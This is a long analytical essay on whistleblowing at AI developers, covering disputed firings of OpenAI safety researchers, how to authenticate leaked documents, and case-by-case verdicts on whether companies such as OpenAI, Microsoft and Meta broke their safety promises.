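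Korbak had a separate reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI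 summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

#### What each side claims

OpenAI's first statement accused the three fired employees of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI has not publicly described any of the information it says they mishandled.

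The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He objects that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets.

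Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked the IT staff to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. They did not, and his messages were mixed with hers on her phone. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. Financial Express reports that she says she immediately told the executive and again asked IT to remove her access. As she understood it, OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly accessed the inbox.

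On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and continue to support open dialogue between its researchers and others. They also asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

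OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company alleged a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", denied that it had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It did not mention the article in The Information. In an internal memo two days earlier, a research leader had "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

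Later in October, OpenAI told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong. Greenblatt denied giving The Information any confidential information.

| Disputed point | OpenAI | The researchers | What could help settle it |
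|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | They broke clear policies more than once | They never shared any outside the company | Surviving messages, the version of the proposal sent to Greenblatt |
| Signal | It was not approved, but was not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | The written rules, and OpenAI's treatment of other staff who used Signal |
| The executive's inbox | The access itself was not the problem | Wang opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Access logs, her requests to IT |
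| Motive | Safety concerns played no part | OpenAI objected to their safety work and outside contacts | The investigators' findings, messages between the managers who decided |

#### What remains unproven

The published evidence doesn't prove either that the three mishandled secrets or that OpenAI fired them for their views on safety. Balesni had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, but that didn't allow him to share everything, and Korbak could have broken a rule while doing his job. If either of them broke a rule, OpenAI could probably describe it without revealing the secret. The company may have legal reasons not to, but an accusation this vague deserves little weight.

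The researchers also have an interest in how people see their dismissal. Disappearing messages make their denial harder to check, since the deleted text might have cleared them or shown that OpenAI was right. Turning the feature on proves very little, because many people who work with valuable secrets use it as a precaution.

OpenAI may also have sincerely but wrongly believed that it had found a leak. Balesni himself has said that part of him hopes it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. And the company had tolerated a good deal of public criticism. According to the newsletter thezvi, Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

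Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, but a letter can't compel a response. House committees could subpoena the records from January, when Democrats take control of the chamber.

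Whether the three count as whistleblowers depends on which of their actions one considers. They raised concerns internally about opaque designs, and Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, which is whistleblowing in the broad sense of warning someone who can act. They say most of their contact with Greenblatt was ordinary research or part of an approved investigation. A court would also consider whether their concerns met the conditions of a whistleblower statute.

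### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and Izmailov had spent time on the same team. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what information the company thought the two had leaked.

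Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI actually fired him for taking security concerns to its board. OpenAI had told him which act it was punishing, so he could answer the accusation in public and others could judge his answer. By contrast, the three researchers dismissed in 2026 say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

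Both investigations ended with the dismissal of safety researchers who had been talking to outsiders. Leak investigations will tend to find safety researchers even if a company applies its rules fairly, because these researchers probably talk to outside experts more than most of their colleagues do. Strict secrecy rules therefore most affect some of the people best placed to report a broken safety commitment.

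In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues cite her case, but it is hard to judge from outside. The timing looks suspicious, though an employee who raises concerns may also have committed misconduct.

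### What retaliation does to later reports

Retaliation against whistleblowers is common enough that employees have good reason to fear it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large US companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person claimed that they were fired, quit under duress, or had their responsibilities significantly altered. Retaliation seems less common after ordinary reports than in major scandals like these. In a 2010 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals.

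In the same survey, federal employees considered it more important whether their agency would act on a report than whether it would punish them, which suggests that fear isn't the main reason people stay quiet. Fear may matter more at AI developers, because their staff have much less job security than federal employees and can lose very valuable shares if they are dismissed. But a company that never retaliates could still receive few reports if its staff think it won't act on them.

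The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in March 2026 that sweeping secrecy agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. A company could therefore change its contracts and still benefit from the old ones until it told everyone who had signed them about the change.

None of this directly measures how a colleague's dismissal affects the people who remain. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is one side of a dispute and hasn't named them, but frightened employees would be unlikely to want him to. Others might stop using official channels and leak anonymously instead, and a dismissal meant to protect secrets would then put more secrets at risk.

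About three-quarters of the people who have received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme first tried to deal with the problem internally. If AI staff behave similarly, anything that discourages internal reports will probably also reduce the number that later reach regulators.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will get source code and training data and talk with the relevant staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

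However, the agreements make it hard for employees to approach some of these assessors in confidence. If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also bar Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

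Anthropic has offered METR broader access and told its employees to share information except in certain categories, including how its models are built. An OpenAI employee who wants to report a skipped test without the company learning who reported it would probably be better off going to the attorney general than to Apollo.

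## Testing a disclosure before relying on it

A disclosure can mislead even when the informant is honest and the documents are genuine. Before relying on one, a regulator, journalist or board member should protect the source, preserve the material, establish where it came from, test whether it is authentic, find out what is missing, check whether it means what the source claims, and look for corroboration. The order matters because mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to undo. For example, if the recipient alerts the company before anyone has secured the records, there may be nothing left to check.

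Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to finish testing every new model for sabotage before staff start using it. Staff start using a model called M on 2 March. The next day an engineer writes in a work chat, "We never ran the sabotage eval on M before we gave it to research." Someone sends a regulator a screenshot. If the message is genuine and the engineer is right, the developer broke its promise.

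### Protecting the source and the material

Trying to authenticate a document can expose the person who leaked it. In 2017 an anonymous source sent The Intercept, an investigative news site, a classified US intelligence report. According to an FBI affidavit, *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), a news outlet shared its copy with a government agency, which noticed that the pages looked creased, suggesting that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. The agency found that six people had printed it, including Reality Winner. The Intercept admitted in *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017) that it had fallen short of its own standards for protecting anonymous sources. Japan's nuclear regulator was even more careless when it sent Tepco documents with its informant's signature on them.

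The regulator in the invented example therefore shouldn't show the developer the screenshot, because it may contain the leaker's name or other details that only one person's screen would show. The Intercept (2023) warned that objects at the edge of a photographed document can also identify a leaker, and that investigators can link a camera to other pictures its owner has posted. It would be safer to ask for the safety-test records of every model that staff began using that quarter, so that the request doesn't reveal what prompted it. If the regulator has the power, it should also order the company to preserve its logs and messages before asking any questions about M.

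Documents can contain hidden traces too, such as an author's name in a Word file. The Society of Environmental Journalists advises reporters to remove these traces but keep enough information to show that the document is authentic. These aims conflict, so the recipient should keep the original untouched and remove traces only from copies. Recording the original's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file, also helps. The hash can prove that nobody has edited the file since it arrived, but not that it was unedited before then. Journalists who publish documents should check that their redactions work. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends publishing only what the story needs.

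### Where it came from and whether it is authentic

The best way to authenticate a copy is to compare it with the original. The Intercept (2023) describes how one of its reporters did this with 11,000 private Twitter messages between WikiLeaks and its supporters. The source had saved the whole conversation as a web page, which she could easily have edited. She gave the reporter her password, and he logged in and downloaded the conversation again from Twitter's servers. Only someone inside Twitter could have put fake messages there, and even for them it would have been extremely difficult.

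An engineer at an AI developer can't safely offer the same thing, because the account belongs to the employer and a journalist who used it might break the law. A regulator can demand the server's copy of the message from the company, but a journalist will usually have to ask someone else who was in the chat to describe the message from memory before showing them the screenshot.

If nobody can reach the original, the recipient can compare the material with independent data. A hacker sent the same reporter records of 255,000 patients from companies that worked with an anti-vaccine group. The hacker claimed to have taken them from a telehealth website, so the reporter opened an account there and found that it asked for exactly the information in the records. Someone could still have made up the patients, so the reporter compared the email addresses of the 72,000 who had paid with addresses from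 an unrelated hack of Gab, a social network, and found several matches. Some of these people had posted on Gab about their treatment, and the details fitted the records.

Forgers often get small facts wrong. Before the Iraq war, several governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The IAEA compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, according to Voice of America, and concluded that the documents were fake. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the official US inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, lists forged signatures, wrong job titles and a reference to an out-of-date law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

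The United States had obtained copies of the documents in October 2002, and State Department analysts soon doubted them. But the CIA still hadn't checked whether they were authentic when President Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, even though checking a calendar would have revealed one of the errors.

The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) concluded from the forgery that the specific allegations were unfounded, but added that this didn't automatically mean that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. Similarly, if the screenshot about M turned out to be fake, the regulator would have no evidence that the developer had skipped the test, but it wouldn't know that the developer had run it.

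### Forgeries made with AI

In early January 2026, a Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer at a food delivery company accused the company of calculating a "desperation score" for its drivers and offering the most desperate worse pay. The post received 86,000 upvotes. When the journalist Casey Newton asked for proof, the user sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page confidential report full of charts and formulas.

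In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton admits that the report fooled him at first. He asked the Reddit user whether any current or former colleagues could help him understand it, and the user answered "Not really". Newton uploaded the image of the badge to Google's Gemini, which can recognise a hidden watermark in images it makes, and learned that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. When he asked for the user's name and LinkedIn profile, the user ended the conversation.

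A former engineer at a ride-sharing company later explained that the fake report was suspect because companies describe experiments in narrow documents and don't write down plans to exploit people and evade regulators. Real internal records also rarely support every accusation against a company, but this report supported all those in the original post, including some unrelated to the system it was supposed to describe.

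Newton would once have trusted such a report partly because it would have taken so long to forge. AI has removed most of that work, and AI developers' records may be especially easy to imitate because companies publish so many technical papers in a similar style. Forgers can also use a model to check that each date matches its weekday. A watermark check helps only if the forger used a tool that adds the watermark it looks for, so finding no watermark is very little evidence that a document is authentic.

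The watermark showed this badge was fake, but asking for colleagues who can confirm a story should work whichever tool the forger used, because AI doesn't make it much easier to produce a colleague with a verifiable work history. We can't tell from one failed hoax how often such forgeries succeed, because nobody has exposed the successful ones.

Real material can also make fakes more credible. Newton recalls that before France's 2017 presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked a mix of real and fake emails related to Emmanuel Macron's campaign. If someone leaks 50 messages from an AI developer and the regulator authenticates ten, the regulator still needs to check the one that mentions a skipped safety test.

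### Innocent explanations for the message about M

Suppose the regulator obtains the server's copy and the message is genuine. The screenshot showed only one message, so the regulator should read the rest of the conversation. A colleague may have replied a minute later that the evaluation team had run the test on Friday. The engineer's "we" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the whole company or a team of four.

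The regulator should then list the innocent explanations and find the record that would settle each.

| Innocent explanation | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Another team or an outside contractor ran the test | The test log, with the date and the exact version of the model |
| The developer had already dropped or changed the commitment | The dated framework in force on 2 March |
| The message was a draft that the engineer never sent | The server's record of when the message was sent, and other people's copies |
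| Only the people testing M had access to it | Access permissions and usage logs from 2 March |
| M was an existing model under a new name | The register of model versions, and the framework's definition of a new model |

Finding an unsent draft would prove little, because an engineer can write something true and decide not to send it. But a complete log showing that another team finished the test on 1 March would clear the company, even if the engineer was sincere.

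The disclosure may also be only partly right. If the log shows that another team started the test on 1 March and finished on 4 March, the engineer was wrong to think that nobody had run it. But the company still broke its promise, because staff began using M two days before the team finished the test. A regulator who only asked whether the test had taken place would have missed this, so it helps to rewrite the promise as a precise claim before looking at the evidence.

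The log is good corroboration because it doesn't depend on what the engineer believed. A second employee who confirms the story may add nothing if he learned it from the same chat. News reports can have the same problem. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) also described the fake Uber badge but relied on Newton for that detail, so the two articles are not independent sources. Axios did add DoorDash's denial that the accusations described its business.

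### How Curveball misled governments

US intelligence agencies skipped several of these checks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their main source on Iraq's biological weapons was an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence. He claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories and that he had worked on the project. The US Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

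Largely because of Curveball, US agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to stating with "high confidence" in October 2002 that it had them. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the war, investigators found no evidence that the laboratories had existed.

The WMD Commission found that nobody on the American side had properly vetted him. The Defense Department's human intelligence service saw itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether he was telling the truth, but they could tell only whether his story was plausible. They called him "credible" in the October 2002 estimate, apparently meaning that what he described was technically possible, but policymakers could easily have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

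The Americans also couldn't question him. German intelligence claimed that he would refuse to speak to them and, several times, that he didn't speak English. A US official who met him briefly in May 2000 found his English excellent. That discrepancy should have made the agencies more suspicious, at least of what the Germans were telling them.

His story had already failed one physical test. By 2001, two foreign intelligence services had noticed that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories used to enter and leave a site. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites, which turned evidence against the story into further evidence of Iraqi deception. A regulator could make the same mistake with an AI developer if it treated a missing test log as proof of a cover-up and an existing one as a probable fake,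 because no record could then clear the company.

The apparent corroboration was thin. Three other informants had each supplied a single report about mobile facilities. US officials had formally labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts used it again that autumn. Another took back his claims in October 2003. The CIA also had evidence that some buildings were where Curveball said they were, which suggested he had been there, but not that anyone was making weapons inside.

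Some CIA officers did object. A German representative told one of them in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but warned that his service would deny this publicly. These doubts never reached Powell. The officer who had heard them assumed the agencies had other good sources and didn't realise how much depended on this one.

Curveball's German handlers later told the Los Angeles Times, in *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, that his information was often vague and mostly second-hand, and that they had made clear they couldn't verify it. American analysts, by contrast, were impressed by how detailed and technical his reports were. The Germans had an obvious reason to distance themselves from him after the war. But a CIA message from January 2003 also recorded that they had been unable to verify his reports, and it deserves more weight because it dates from before the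 war, when they didn't yet have that reason.

Some of the evidence against him would have been hard to get before the invasion. Investigators in Iraq later learned from his supervisors, friends and family that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project began there. He also said he had witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. But the agencies had known about the wall since 2001. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall, and the agencies withdrew all his reports.

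### Grievances, money and selective leaks

The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to get permanent asylum. Before the war, one officer had noticed that he became less cooperative once he had the resettlement help he needed, and she thought he might have been embellishing. A change like this is better evidence of lying than the motive alone, since most asylum seekers have the same motive and don't invent weapons programmes.

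Media Helping Media's *How to deal with leaks and tip-offs* advises journalists to find out who is leaking and why, but this isn't always possible or wise. In Nieman Reports' *The Ethics of Leaks*, David Cay Johnston explains that he didn't try to trace the person who mailed him two pages of Donald Trump's 2005 tax return, though he had the postmarked envelope, because he worried that doing so would discourage other leakers. He could manage without knowing who sent the pages because a tax return can be checked on its own merits, but a recipient who has only an anonymous person's word needs to know who that person is.

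An angry former employee may be right about what happened at the company. If a regulator has the test log from the company's server, it doesn't matter whether the engineer who pointed to it wanted revenge. Motive matters more when the evidence is the engineer's memory of a conversation.

A source's financial interests can make a disclosure more or less credible. Baker and colleagues note that rewards for whistleblowers could encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the claim. A rival's employee or an investor betting against the company might also profit from a false story. But AI developers' staff often own valuable shares in their employer, so those who report the company may be acting against their own financial interests.

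Motives also affect what a source leaves out. An engineer who opposed a release might leak genuine results from the one test the model failed and leave out the 19 it passed. The recipient can ask the source for the records the company would use in its defence. An honest source usually knows what these are, but may not be able to get them. If the source becomes evasive, the recipient should suspect that the selection is misleading.

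### Responding when the evidence stays ambiguous

Sometimes the checks are inconclusive. In the example, the developer might reply that it ran the test on M but its system automatically deleted the log. Baker and colleagues list five ways inspectors could respond to ambiguous findings under an international AI agreement, in roughly increasing order of severity.

The mildest step is to request clarification. Arms-control agreements have sometimes set up permanent commissions of experts to deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations. For M, the regulator could ask who ran the test, when they finished and where they reported the result. This takes little effort and may resolve an honest confusion within a day. But such a request also alerted Tepco that someone had accused it, so the regulator should order records preserved before asking.

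If the answers are inadequate, the inspectors could open a focused investigation of the people, sites or activities in doubt. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant recount its material, which is slow and expensive. For M, investigators could interview the evaluation team separately and look for other traces of the test, such as records of the computing time it used. A company that wants to avoid this burden has a reason to keep its test logs.

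Inspectors could then verify more intrusively than the rules normally allow. Baker and colleagues suggest letting more people examine a developer's records directly, starting with its most relevant employees and, if necessary, ending with inspectors who read its code. The employees already know many of the developer's secrets, so starting with them reduces the risk of a leak.

In extreme cases, inspectors could demand a precautionary pause, in which the developer turns off some or all of its computing clusters while they investigate. This could be extremely expensive. A regulator worried only about M could make a much narrower request, such as withdrawing M from staff until someone has repeated the test. If the test takes three days, the developer loses three days of using one model, which seems reasonable even on fairly weak evidence. Because a competitor could forge a screenshot to halt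 a rival's work, shutting down the clusters would require much stronger evidence, or a danger so serious and immediate that waiting would be reckless.

Finally, the enforcers could impose part of a penalty, or a whole one with some probability. This would discourage a developer from committing one large violation through a series of small ambiguous ones. It might work under a treaty whose members had agreed to it, but a US court is unlikely to fine a company for a breach that the state thinks it probably didn't commit. A domestic regulator could instead record each unresolved case and inspect the company more often.

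These options also depend on who received the disclosure. A board can order its company to stop using M immediately, whereas a regulator needs legal authority and a journalist can only ask questions and publish. The Intercept advises reporters who publish something they couldn't authenticate to say so clearly, since someone else may be able to check it.

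## What insiders have shown about promises at AI developers

Insiders have revealed a good deal about how AI developers behave, but they have rarely proved that a developer broke a promise. In several cases the insider and the developer agree on the main facts, but the promise was worded too loosely for those facts to contradict it.

Each case below gets one of four verdicts. A promise is "broken" if the evidence shows that the company did not do what it said it would, and "probably broken" if that is only the most likely explanation. A case is "disputed" if the company offers a conflicting account or interprets the promise differently. It is "not shown" if the insiders' claims could all be true without the company having broken the promise.

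### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems that might be smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, days after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced that they were leaving. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and routinely refused it "flex" compute, extra capacity researchers can request between the company's quarterly budgets.

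Kahn relied on people's accounts, not budget documents. His sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk at the time. Leike supported part of the story under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He was very well placed to know, but a team can struggle for compute even if it gets everything it was promised.

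None of the sources doubted that the team was short of compute, but they disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that the sources coordinated their accounts.

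But it is unclear how much compute the team should have had by May 2024. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, a promise of 20 units every year would have entitled the team to about 17 in its first ten months. A promise of 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, would have entitled it to about four. The source also mentioned a third possibility, 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth, which would have entitled the team to less than two units by then.

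So a team that had received far less than 20% might still have been on schedule. To test this, a checker would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it gave the team each quarter. The people who ran the quarterly budget would have known both.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work to make future models safe, which was closer to the Superalignment team's purpose.

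OpenAI probably broke this promise. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could in theory still keep it by giving the compute to other researchers working on the same problem. But if OpenAI had planned to use most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have had little reason to disband the team in the first. If it has since used the compute for this research, it could easily publish the figures.

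Baker and colleagues rely on Kahn's article for their example of an AI company falling short of a commitment to invest in safety, so their paper isn't an independent source for the claim.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test major new models internally and externally before releasing them. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of the company's new safety framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited three anonymous people who said members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the framework's tests to meet the launch date. The testers compressed the evaluations into a single week.

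One of the three complained that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Planning the party early was embarrassing, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result, since a company with another model ready to launch could sensibly book a party in advance. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that he and senior executives had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

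The representative also said the team had prepared for weeks, doing dry runs before it had the final model and lining up human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought one week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, to comply with the White House commitments.

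Both sides therefore agree that the testing took a week. Such corroboration is unusual, and it matters more than the number of anonymous critics because the preparedness team had an interest in making its work look thorough.

These accounts still do not show that OpenAI broke its commitments. The White House commitments set no minimum time for testing, and the three critics did not claim that OpenAI had skipped a test. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process", which could mean that the tests were worthless or only that they were unpleasant to run. The framework called for third-party auditors only if OpenAI judged the risks high enough, so OpenAI might have complied with it without using any.

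The most useful records would be about the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders. The preparedness team had warned the group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Dated messages showing that the group received its scorecard after the launch would be much stronger evidence against OpenAI than the length of the testing, because the tests could not then have informed the group's advice on whether to launch.

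William Saunders, a former research engineer, also described in the article a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests took place, so his account makes the allegation more believable but adds no evidence about that week.

The story led to a new promise. Held said OpenAI had committed to allocating more time for testing in future. The promise is vague, but anyone checking it can at least compare the time given to later tests with the week that GPT-4o got.

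### Did Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without approval?

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee to approve releases of OpenAI's models. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of events leading up to Altman's removal, recounts that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board about it. In winter 2022, he had told the board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one.

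Microsoft publicly launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. It soon became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. According to Fortune (2023), users in India appear to have encountered the chatbot months before the launch, which fits the account of a quiet test there.

That month Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". If the tests used only earlier models, Microsoft wasn't testing GPT-4 there and didn't need approval to do so. But the statement is about how the tests began, and it would still be true if Microsoft had added GPT-4 two years later.

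The promise was probably broken, though the public evidence is thin. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* is a second-hand account, and the committee's minutes would be far better evidence. Whether the promise was broken also depends on exactly what the two companies had agreed. A rule that the committee must approve every public release might not cover a trial with a limited number of users, and Microsoft's engineers could have sincerely thought that it didn't.

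Microsoft's server logs and the committee's minutes would settle most of this. The logs would show which model answered Indian users on a given day, and the minutes would show what the committee had approved by then and whether it had approved one enhancement or three. Toner could discover the discrepancy because Altman had given the board a number rather than a vague assurance that the committee was happy, which would have been very hard to check.

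### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing legal clearance

A similar dispute became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company, claiming it had improperly abandoned its non-profit purpose. The lawsuit forced former executives to testify under oath about matters OpenAI would surely have preferred to keep private.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviews models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

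Harrison Dupré's article does not name the model. It was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, because Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a very similar accusation about that model. He contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

At the trial, Molo put this accusation to a governance expert, David Schizer, who replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. As the Piedmont Exedra explains, Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove his facts, and it was not his job to decide whether they were true. His answer is therefore an opinion on how serious the conduct would be, not evidence that Altman engaged in it.

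Murati is a fairly credible witness. She runs a rival AI company, so she might benefit if OpenAI looked bad, but she risked prosecution if she lied. She had also wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller explanation of why it had removed him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Her testimony is about what Altman told her, however, and doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review. She could have sent the model to the safety board anyway if she realised in time that the lawyers had not cleared it. The record of the board's meetings would show whether it reviewed the model and when. OpenAI might be able to withhold the legal advice as privileged, but privilege wouldn't cover whether the board met.

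In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo containing screenshots. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* identifies the memo as Exhibit 19. Screenshots from 2023 could be better evidence than what witnesses remember years later, provided that they cover the safety review and someone has checked them against the original messages. The memo is also selective, because Sutskever chose what to include while he was trying to persuade the directors to act.

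Press reports of testimony are a poor substitute for the transcript, because someone who reads only one report may blame the wrong person. Khaleej Times reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk. Khaleej Times is almost certainly right, because Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and Murati was describing the company under Altman.

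OpenAI's general defence was that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor, Bloomberg Government reports. That gives us a reason to distrust Musk's lawyers, but it does little to rebut Murati, who had no part in bringing the case. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict didn't clear Altman of misleading Murati, because the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit structure, and a jury could believe her testimony and still reject Musk's claims.

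There is therefore good evidence that Altman gave Murati a false assurance about a safety review, but it does not show that the review requirement was breached.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them.

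Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibited content that sexualises children.

This case has the best insider evidence of all these, because Reuters had the document itself rather than someone's memory of it, and Meta confirmed that it was real. If an outsider testing the chatbots had found an alarming conversation, Meta could have dismissed it as a malfunction. The document showed that Meta's rules allowed at least some of this behaviour.

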